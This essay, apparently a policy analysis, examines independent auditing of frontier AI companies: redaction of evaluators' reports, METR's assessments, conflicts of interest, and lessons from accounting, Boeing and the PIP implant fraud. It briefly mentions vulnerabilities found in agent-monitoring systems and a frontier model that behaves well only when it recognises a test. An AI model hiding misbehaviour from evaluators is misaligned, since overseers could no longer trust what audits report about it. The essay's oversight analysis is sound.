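Drug research shows how badly missing results can distort a public record. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with what appeared in medical journals. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the agency's figure was 51%. The study couldn't establish whether companies, researchers or journal editors were to blame. It could measure the distortion because the agency had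 the complete set of results, but nobody holds a complete set for voluntary AI assessments.

If METR named all the participants at the start, a company that left would have to explain why. Some companies might then refuse to join, so letting companies leave quietly was defensible for a first pilot. It would be harder to justify in a regular assessment of the whole industry.

The older kind of arrangement continued after the pilot. On 1 September 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had been allowed to review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final wording. The text came from Anthropic's system card, and a company has more right to edit its own document than someone else's. METR explained the arrangement at the top of the page.

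### The assessment of 5 November

METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic controlled the evidence. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information.

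METR used both of these rights. It told readers that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. In a review of Anthropic's August risk report, which came out on the same day under the same terms, METR described every redaction important to its conclusions.

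In the autumn, METR had a clearer right to discuss redactions than in the pilot, yet readers saw less of the evidence behind its main conclusions, probably because METR had seen more. In the pilot, METR reported that it knew of no important redacted evidence beyond what it had noted. In the autumn, Anthropic showed it training metrics and results from unreleased models that rivals would want. A company that shows its examiner only harmless material has nothing to redact, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness.

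Publication was also faster. METR's access for the assessment ran until 29 October, according to Brinsa, and the report came out a week later. The pilot's report appeared about nine weeks after its assessment period ended on 16 March. Dealing with four companies takes longer than dealing with one, but a frontier AI company can have a new model in use within nine weeks.

### What the companies asked for in private

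In September Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

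The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators. That would protect secrets, but engineers are less likely to admit mistakes to an evaluator when a colleague is listening. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. If that rule had applied to whole organisations, METR couldn't have reached its agreement with OpenAI in November while it was working at Anthropic. A rule for individual staff would be much easier to follow, at least for an organisation large enough to form two teams.

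Until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what outside evaluators published, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not describe all its work with evaluators, because those it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

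The sources were anonymous, and they described bargaining positions, which companies often give up. But the positions are hard to reconcile with what both companies had publicly promised only weeks earlier. They suggest that evaluators had to negotiate for their independence even after the chief executives had endorsed it.

### The terms they announced

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. 春夏冬 reported that Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis. The company wants evaluators to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions", but it gave computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. The November assessment was largely about how fast Anthropic's training and research were improving, so heavy redactions were unsurprising. The redactions were also consistent with Amodei's promise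 as Reuters quoted it, which mentioned key findings but not the evidence for them.

Anthropic makes an exception for new evaluators. It told Reuters that it keeps the right to review and sign off their reports while they learn how its models work. New evaluators will make mistakes, and a company should be able to point them out, but it needs only a right to comment to do that. A right to sign off also lets it block a correct report. Accenture became an evaluator only in September, so the exception may well apply to it. If so, Anthropic could block reports by an evaluator it also pays.

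The clearest account of OpenAI's terms is Apollo's description of their agreement, which Mowshowitz quotes. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can assess those conclusions.

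That is a good rule, but it would be hard to enforce. A damaging finding about training will nearly always involve confidential details, so OpenAI could usually cite confidentiality instead of admitting that it disliked the finding. Apollo's right to explain the effect of a redaction is probably the better protection, because OpenAI gains less from a cut that makes readers suspicious.

Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could ask OpenAI for a formal statement or look for the gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but it could not repeat what the engineer had said.

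This protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings, and any careful investigator would want to confirm such a remark anyway. But OpenAI also controls which records Apollo can see. If the agreement doesn't cover the records that would prove the engineer right, the public learns only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

### The case for redaction

Publishing some findings, such as exactly how a model's safeguards failed, would help attackers. Even critics of the companies mostly accept this. A short delay until the company has fixed the fault is often enough to address the risk.

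Trade secrets matter too, because a company may have spent years and billions of dollars on methods that a rival could copy from a few numbers. If every confidential fact an examiner sees is likely to become public, the company will show examiners less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions in METR's assessment but accepted them if that was what it took to get the report. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.)

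Leaks from evaluators are also a reasonable worry. METR described its two security incidents of 2026 as near misses. The risk of leaks is a reason to keep secrets off an evaluator's computers, but it has little to do with what goes into a finished report.

In November, Anthropic gave a reason more specific to AI, telling METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to an Associated Press story that Brinsa cites, he defended them on commercial grounds and because rivals could use the details to speed up their own research. People who think AI is advancing too quickly have some reason to agree with him, because if a report showed which research methods had sped up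 progress the most, every competitor would adopt them, including the least careful.

Still, the argument benefits Anthropic, because redaction that slows its rivals also protects its lead, just as it is selling shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed, and Anthropic itself may not know. Its sincerity would be easier to judge if it agreed to release the redacted evidence later, once rivals could no longer gain much from it. The Federal Reserve does something similar with its emergency loans to banks, publishing the borrowers' names about two years later, when the news is unlikely to start a run. Two years is a very long time in AI, but releasing the evidence after six or twelve months would still let scientists check whether METR had judged it well.

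### What readers lose

Companies often most want to protect the evidence that readers most need. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, Mowshowitz notes that in METR's November assessment, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop its research from speeding up further. A legislator would need that analysis to judge how urgent the problem is, but a rival could use it to decide where to invest.

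Readers who cannot see the evidence have to trust the examiner. METR, quoted by Brinsa, acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR has earned some of that trust by disclosing the weaknesses of its own arrangements. But readers would also have to trust examiners with shorter records, including some whom the company pays.

Cotra, who works at METR, made the best case against this in September. In her view, outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they should be able to read the evidence and disagree with the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. This would also make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator, because other experts could see that the work was weak. And it would bring in people who would suffer from a catastrophe but have much less to gain from moving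 fast than company employees.

Cotra also wants companies to learn from one another's published evidence. Sharing detailed information privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult, so company researchers read rivals' system cards and risk reports, which are usually too vague to copy. This aim is mostly compatible with Anthropic's wish to keep rivals from learning, because the two mostly concern different methods. If a better way of monitoring AI agents spreads, it makes every company safer, while a better way of training them mainly makes every company faster. A contract could therefore let companies redact methods that improve capabilities but forbid them to redact safety practices. The parties would still argue about methods that are both.

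Cotra doesn't expect perfect openness. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in included an appendix on its methods but left out its prompts and code. She thinks a careful reader could still interpret that report about as well as she could, which isn't true of the November assessment.

### Ways to check a redaction

The easiest remedy is a statement of what the company withheld and how much it mattered, like METR's table. American courts require something similar of the government. Since *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), an agency that refuses to release documents under the Freedom of Information Act has generally had to list and justify each item it withholds, so that the requester can challenge the decision in court. California's SB 53 has a milder rule for the safety documents that AI developers must publish. A developer that redacts one must describe and justify the redaction, as far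 as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The rule does not cover an outside evaluator's report.

Readers can use a good statement to judge how cautious to be about a conclusion, but it doesn't help them decide whether the conclusion is right. It also relies on the examiner's opinion of what mattered. In METR's pilot, readers learned nothing about the cuts METR considered minor.

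Someone with authority could instead receive an unredacted copy. The company's board is the easiest choice, because the secrets stay inside the company. Under the White House accord, a board committee is already supposed to receive the auditors' reports. Directors can act on what they read, but they have a duty to the company and share its commercial interests. Shareholders may welcome a finding that research is speeding up, even if it would alarm the public.

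A regulator is better placed to act for the public. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to commission a yearly audit. A platform may remove confidential information from the published report, but it must send regulators the complete version and explain the removals. The same rule would suit AI audits in Europe, where the AI Office can already demand documents. It would be riskier in the United States, where the government's testing centre has stopped publishing and politicians can replace its head at will. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should see METR's full report, and backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could work once, but issuing one depends on which party runs the committee, and a company that expected one might write less down.

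Whether the reader is a board or an agency, the public has to trust it as well as the examiner. An independent expert could restore some of the redacted evidence to the published report. When the company and the examiner disagreed about a passage, the expert would read it and decide whether the risk of publishing it outweighed the public's interest.

The US government has such a body for its own secrets, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which hears appeals when an agency refuses a request to declassify a document. For most of the documents it has ruled on, the panel has released at least part of what the agency had withheld. People presumably appeal the weakest refusals, so agencies may be right more often than this suggests. But the panel's record is a good reason not to give the owner of a secret the final decision on whether to release it.

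AI companies would need to find judges who understand frontier models, can keep secrets and have no ties to either side. The field is so small that there may be only a few dozen. The judge would also have to rule quickly, perhaps within ten working days, and the contract would have to specify what happens to the disputed passage if the judge misses the deadline. Leaving it out by default would let a company win by overwhelming the judge with objections, but publishing it by default could make a dangerous detail public just because the judge was late. It would be safer to leave the passage out, publish the rest on schedule with the dispute marked, and add the passage later if the judge allows it.

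## Competence, conflicts of interest and who checks the auditors

When a company redacts the evidence behind a report, readers have to trust the people who saw the evidence. Those people need to understand frontier models well enough to judge them, and they shouldn't have personal reasons to favor the company. Few people meet both conditions, because frontier AI companies keep their methods secret and the surest way to learn those methods is to work there.

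### The shortage of examiners

Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team. If nobody on the audit team knows a particular job, he argues, the team can't audit it. At a frontier company, that would require people who understand large training runs, computer security and biological weapons, as well as people who can interview staff and trace a decision through the records.

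Probably no outside group has that range. METR had about 35 employees in September 2026, according to a figure Gyges cites. Its autumn assessment of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

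Some valuable work needs very few people. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar results from a three-week test at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. But only highly skilled people can do this work, and every other kind of evaluation needs them too.

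Experience also matters because many results depend on judgement. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own index of model capability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, Bot Mutiny reports. An inexperienced team might not notice how much the result depended on the method, and a biased one could choose the method that gave the answer the company preferred.

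AI can do some of an auditor's work. METR used its free tokens from Anthropic mostly for data analysis. This lets a small team do more, but it also means using a company's product to audit that company. An evaluator worried that a model might hide misbehaviour could repeat the most important analyses with a rival company's model.

Firms from other fields could supply some of the missing skills. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine a company's internal controls, but that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations form consortia or subcontract the parts of an assessment they can't do.

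The scarcest skill is knowing how companies build frontier models. Many people who have it used to work at those companies, still have friends there and could earn more by going back. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that AI companies and safety officials defend these ties by saying that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. They are right about the skills, so strict conflict rules would exclude some of the best examiners.

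### Rules on conflicts of interest

American financial auditors have dealt with these problems for decades, and their rules are a useful starting point. An auditor who works on a client's accounts can't own any of its shares, and neither can the auditor's spouse or dependants. This rule is harder to apply in AI, because people who leave a private AI company often keep shares they can't sell immediately. US law lets federal officials postpone capital gains tax on shares they must sell to avoid a conflict of interest. Congress could offer AI evaluators the same relief, which would remove one good reason for keeping their shares.

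Owning shares in a rival can also create a conflict of interest, since a harsh report on Anthropic could benefit someone who owns part of OpenAI. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points to a rule that American heart specialists use when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

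Bak-Coleman mainly criticises AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Its employment question covers only jobs held at the company being evaluated or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so someone who left the company a month earlier can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. One contributor to METR's report on four companies, including OpenAI, had come from OpenAI, and Bak-Coleman notes that the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention this.

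A cooling-off period goes further than disclosure by keeping people away from work that involves a recent employer. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm can't audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. These would waste more expertise in AI than in accounting, because knowledge of how companies train models may be out of date after two years. A reasonable compromise would keep former employees away from their old company for a year or two but let them examine others, provided they had sold their shares.

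An evaluator who hopes to join a company has a conflict of interest even before changing jobs. American financial auditors must tell their firm when they discuss a job with a client, and the firm must take them off the audit. According to Bak-Coleman, METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed the talks, which was more than AEF-1's employment question required, but disclosure did not reduce the evaluator's interest in pleasing a possible employer.

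Rules on personal relationships are the hardest to write, because nobody can list every friendship. Financial auditors do face limits on them. In 2016 the accounting firm Ernst & Young paid about $9.3 million to settle two cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission. One of its partners had become too close a friend of a client's finance chief, and another had a romantic relationship with a client's chief accountant. AEF-1 covers shares held by an evaluator's spouse or dependants, but Bak-Coleman says nothing specific in its checklist would catch shares the evaluator had given to a sibling.

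An auditor can also lose its objectivity by selling advice to a company it audits, because it may later have to judge its own work. Sarbanes-Oxley bars firms from auditing a company if they also keep its books or design its financial systems. Desai warns of the same problem in AI, where a firm might help a developer design its safety controls and then assess them.

A milder conflict of interest can arise without any payment. METR developed an early approach in which companies tie their safeguards to what their models can do, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. METR would be well placed to check whether a company follows such a policy, but someone with less of a stake in the answer should judge whether these policies are good enough.

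Disclosure is the easiest rule to follow and to agree on, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it close up. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. An evaluator's list of conflicts is useful to readers who can check the evidence, but less useful when the company has redacted that evidence.

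Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) combines several of these approaches. Staff with a financial interest in a company don't take part in work on it, and Apollo's pay can't depend on its findings. Apollo still thinks evaluators should be paid fairly.

### METR and its friends

In the public summary of its conflict policy, METR promises to reduce conflicts "where possible" and to disclose any that remain. The policy therefore allows an evaluator with a known conflict to take part, as happened with the job talks. A large accounting firm can usually find another partner with no ties to the client, but an organisation of 35 people may have nobody else who can do the work.

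METR has also acknowledged, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted some AI company staff. This disclosure is useful, but it covers the whole organisation. Readers would learn more if each report stated whether anyone on the team had a close relationship with someone at the company, and whether METR had kept anyone off the team for that reason. METR could do this without naming anyone.

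Gyges thinks these ties disqualify METR. In reply to Dario Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, Gyges argued that METR staff would mostly be "hanging out with their friends or their boss' friends at work". Gyges also argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to step aside, as would one whose managers had that kind of history with the client's managers.

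Gyges also traces money from Anthropic's investors to METR. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it funded the research centre that METR split off from. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Coefficient had funded that programme. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the $10 million to reach METR, but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

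Gyges adds that METR is too small even to record what a company with thousands of employees is doing, and that its staff know Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice".

The best reply is METR's subsequent check of Anthropic's claim about how much AI had sped up its research. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. A private version, which METR could read, gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR published this in November, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. An auditor with no ties to the industry might have missed the difference or not known that it mattered.

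METR can also answer that it never claimed to be a regulator. According to *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, it said in 2024 that it did not mean to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". Amodei made the comparison with banking, but Gyges blames METR for not correcting it.

This reply answers part of the criticism. METR's friends at Anthropic didn't stop it from publishing a correction that made the company look less than frank. But a report that Anthropic's research is speeding up may please investors, so it was a weaker test of METR's independence than a finding that would cost the company money. METR has been a check in the sense that it can tell the public what a company left out, but Gyges is right that it can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, and it has no way to give itself that power.

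Gyges proposed that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. This is a good idea, and METR could easily afford it. The review couldn't show whether friendship had made a report more lenient, but readers would no longer have to rely on METR's own account of its ties.

### The attack on effective altruists

Curi reported in September 2026 that some White House officials and AI executives also think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. Critics singled out people at METR for ties to those companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who has since taken up his role at OpenAI's foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined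 the foundation after the investigation had ended. That answers part of the objection, but under a rule covering future jobs, it would also matter when he and the foundation began discussing the role.

Critics have treated evaluators' personal ties to companies and their membership of a movement as the same problem. A marriage or a recent job gives an evaluator a personal interest in a company, which the ordinary rules can deal with. Membership of a movement is closer to a point of view. It may affect which dangers an evaluator looks for, and people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe may read unclear evidence as a warning. But nearly everyone who understands frontier AI has strong opinions about it, and if the government excluded evaluators for their beliefs, it could choose the ones least likely to find a problem. It would be better to have people with different views examine the same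 evidence and to publish their disagreements.

The alternatives have conflicts of their own. Curi mentions Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that already evaluates AI for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, fairly criticised many existing evaluations for not measuring how often models create software vulnerabilities. But Booz Allen earns nearly all its revenue from the US government, so it might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed the administration. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. They have the skills, but each would gain from delaying a rival.

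### Who counts as an auditor?

The White House accord calls for companies to hire an independent auditor or evaluator but, as Desai points out, doesn't specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. One might give a team of specialists several months to look for problems, while another might pay a consultancy to confirm in a fortnight that its safety procedures exist. The second audit would be cheaper and would probably produce a more flattering report, but both companies could announce that they had passed an independent audit.

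A vague definition also makes careful auditors lose business, because companies have little reason to pay for a demanding audit if customers can't tell it from an easy one. The December deadline for hiring auditors is so close that the first contracts may set the standard by default.

Desai says in the article that she has a commercial interest in the subject, because her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance. Her proposed remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. These would probably give firms like hers, which already hold accreditations, an advantage over small research groups that don't. That is a reason to look closely at any definition of "qualified", but her description of the gap in the accord is accurate.

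One product she praises shows what established auditors can offer. The American accountants' professional body and the AI Underwriting Company have combined SOC 2, a common examination of a firm's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This could work well for a business that sells a customer-service agent, but it is much less clear that it could detect a frontier model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

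### What happened after Arthur Andersen

Until 2002, American accounting firms checked one another. Every three years, each firm had another review its procedures and a sample of its audits, and no large firm had ever failed. In January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt, Andersen announced that it had passed its latest review, by Deloitte. Eight days later, Andersen disclosed that it had destroyed documents about Enron. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but Andersen had long since lost its clients.

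Congress responded with Sarbanes-Oxley, which replaced peer review with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit. The SEC appoints the board's five members and approves its rules and budget. A compulsory levy, mostly on listed companies, funds it. Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the board, which can fine auditors, ban individuals and cancel a firm's registration.

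The board inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors choose which audits to review, usually risky ones, then read the working papers and question the auditors. They mainly look for cases where a firm approved a company's accounts without enough evidence. They found such failures in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The 2024 figure for the American arms of the four biggest firms was 20%. These rates don't describe audits in general, because inspectors pick difficult ones. The accounts may also have been correct despite the lack of evidence. But the rates show that even experienced professionals with detailed standards often fell short in the audits inspected.

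Inspection seems to make auditors more careful. Phillip Lamoreaux tested this in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), using a diplomatic dispute in which some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory, even those whose clients sold shares in the United States. Auditors in countries that allowed inspections were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weak internal controls. The countries differed in other ways too, but the pattern is what one would expect if auditors worked harder when they might be inspected.

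The board has had its own conflicts. Between 2015 and 2017 the accounting firm KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Some came from former board employees whom KPMG had hired, and a later one came from an employee still at the board. KPMG staff then rechecked the paperwork for the listed audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI company or its auditor could do much the same by hiring someone who knew which tests an inspector planned to repeat.

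The board is also not well protected from politicians. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court removed the members' protection from dismissal by the SEC, and after *Slaughter* the president can dismiss the SEC's commissioners. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the proposal.

### Accrediting AI auditors

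Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They also want an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, which would be useful because a group may be excellent at testing AI agents but know little about physical security. They suggest that, until such a body exists, companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of audit quality.

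Staff at METR, Apollo and other evaluators probably know best what a good audit requires, but established evaluators can write entry rules that keep newcomers out. For example, a rule that lead auditors must have years of experience with frontier models would favour former company employees and exclude a capable university group. Practical tests would be fairer. The accrediting body could give applicants a model with a hidden fault and see who finds it.

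The new body would also have to hire from the same small group of experts as the companies, the auditors and the government testing centres. It might need only a dozen at first, because there are so few audits to inspect. But those dozen could no longer do audits themselves, and most would have worked for an organisation they were now judging.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give private bodies a larger role. Hadfield previously advised OpenAI, so both have ties to companies that their scheme would cover. They set it out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023):

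- The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of a certain kind of accident.
- It licenses private regulators that can show they have a way to achieve those results.
- AI companies must buy the services of one licensed regulator and obey its rules.
- The regulators compete for clients by finding cheaper or less disruptive methods.
- The government measures the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

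Unlike ordinary auditors, who check companies against someone else's standard, these private regulators would also write the detailed rules. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write those rules themselves, and that competition would reward firms that invent better ways to control AI.

Regulators could also compete for clients by being lenient, since companies would choose their regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring results. That could work for frequent harms, such as errors in medical advice, because a lax regulator's clients would soon have higher rates of harm than other companies.

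The government can't judge regulators by their results in the same way when the harm is a catastrophe. Suppose it wants the chance of a major accident to stay below 1% per company per year. If the true risk were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no accident in *n* company-years would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% only after about 300 company-years. With six frontier companies, the government would have to wait about 50 years before a clean record gave it good evidence that the regulators were meeting the target. Long before that, it would have to judge them by their methods, which requires the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

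California considered a version of the idea in SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 with support from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification. The state would license private bodies, later called independent verification organisations, to certify AI models and applications. Certification would be voluntary, but early versions of the bill gave certified developers some legal protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The attorney general could cancel a body's licence if it lost its independence from the AI industry, if its methods became obsolete or if a model it had certified caused significant harm.

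The legal protection is the most contested part. One argument for it is that it gives companies a reason to submit to checks that no law requires. Another is that courts struggle to decide what "reasonable care" means for a new technology. But a company would want its protection from lawsuits at the lowest cost, so it would tend to choose the least demanding verifier. If that verifier missed something and a person was injured, the company's certificate would make it harder for that person to win compensation. The bill could have reduced this danger by making careless verifiers pay part of the damages.

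### Boeing: when the inspectors work for the company

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers do some of its certification work. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees could approve designs and tests on the agency's behalf. Boeing paid and managed them, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised the arrangement.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots, based on readings from a single sensor. During development, Boeing let MCAS move the tail surface about four times as far as originally planned, and key FAA officials didn't know about the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the planes crashed after faulty readings triggered the software, killing 346 people.

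A committee of the House of Representatives found in 2020 that some of the Boeing employees with FAA authority had known about problems that never reached the agency. One problem was that a Boeing pilot in a simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software, a delay Boeing classed as potentially catastrophic. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had perceived potential "undue pressure".

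Flying became much safer during decades in which the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees, so delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes. The agency could never have hired enough engineers to check every part itself. In the 737 MAX case, the FAA knew too little about the most dangerous system to ask the right questions, and the people who knew more answered to Boeing's managers. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in which employees may act for it, protected their right to speak to the agency directly and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

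Embedded AI evaluators are better placed than Boeing's delegates because another organisation employs them. But no American agency is entitled to their findings, and none has engineers who could take over if the evaluators missed something.

### PIP: when the inspectors announce their visits

The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived its outside inspector for years. Under European law, private certifiers called "notified bodies", rather than government inspectors, approved breast implants. National governments authorised these certifiers, but each manufacturer chose and paid its own. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German firm.

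PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so staff had time to hide the evidence. It reviewed PIP's design documents and quality system but did not test the implants or examine the business records, which could have shown that the company was buying far too little of the approved gel. French government inspectors investigating an unusual number of ruptures discovered the fraud in March 2010. By then surgeons had put PIP implants into hundreds of thousands of women.

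TÜV argued that it was a victim of the fraud and had done what the law required. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly supported it in *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017). The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records, though it had to act if there were signs that a product might break the rules. A French appeals court still found TÜV negligent in 2021.

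An AI auditor who reads a company's safety policy and meets staff by appointment would be doing roughly what TÜV did. A company that wanted to cheat could show the auditor one version of a model and use another internally. To catch this, the auditor would need to arrive without warning and choose which running system to test. The auditor could also compare records from different sources, such as the computing power the company paid for and the training runs it disclosed.

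The notified bodies also needed closer supervision. In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with dangerous flaws and found a notified body willing to approve it. The EU then began sending joint teams of officials to examine the notified bodies, and a new law in 2017 required surprise inspections of manufacturers at least every five years. Many notified bodies gave up or lost their authorisation. So few remained that manufacturers couldn't get certificates in time, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines by several years to keep existing devices on the market.

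An AI accreditation body could soon face the same difficulty with far fewer firms. If only three firms can audit a frontier company and one does poor work, removing its accreditation may leave some companies without an auditor. The accreditation body would be more willing to remove accreditation if it could first suspend individual auditors, restrict a firm to the subjects it handles well or have another team repeat the faulty part of an audit.

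## Legal protection for employees, researchers and campaign groups

Even auditors who can arrive without warning need to know which records to ask for, and employees can often tell them. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees brought 17% of the cases to light, outside auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person reported being fired, pushed into resigning or given significantly different work.

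AI watchdogs also depend on academics and hobbyists who test models without a contract, and on campaign groups that read companies' documents closely. A company can ban or sue these researchers, and it can overwhelm a small nonprofit with legal work.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused and risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press coverage, OpenAI dropped the threat and released former employees from the promise. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause.

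Agreements like this can mislead a watchdog even if the company never enforces them. When a former employee declines an interview, the watchdog can't tell whether they have nothing to report or are afraid to speak.

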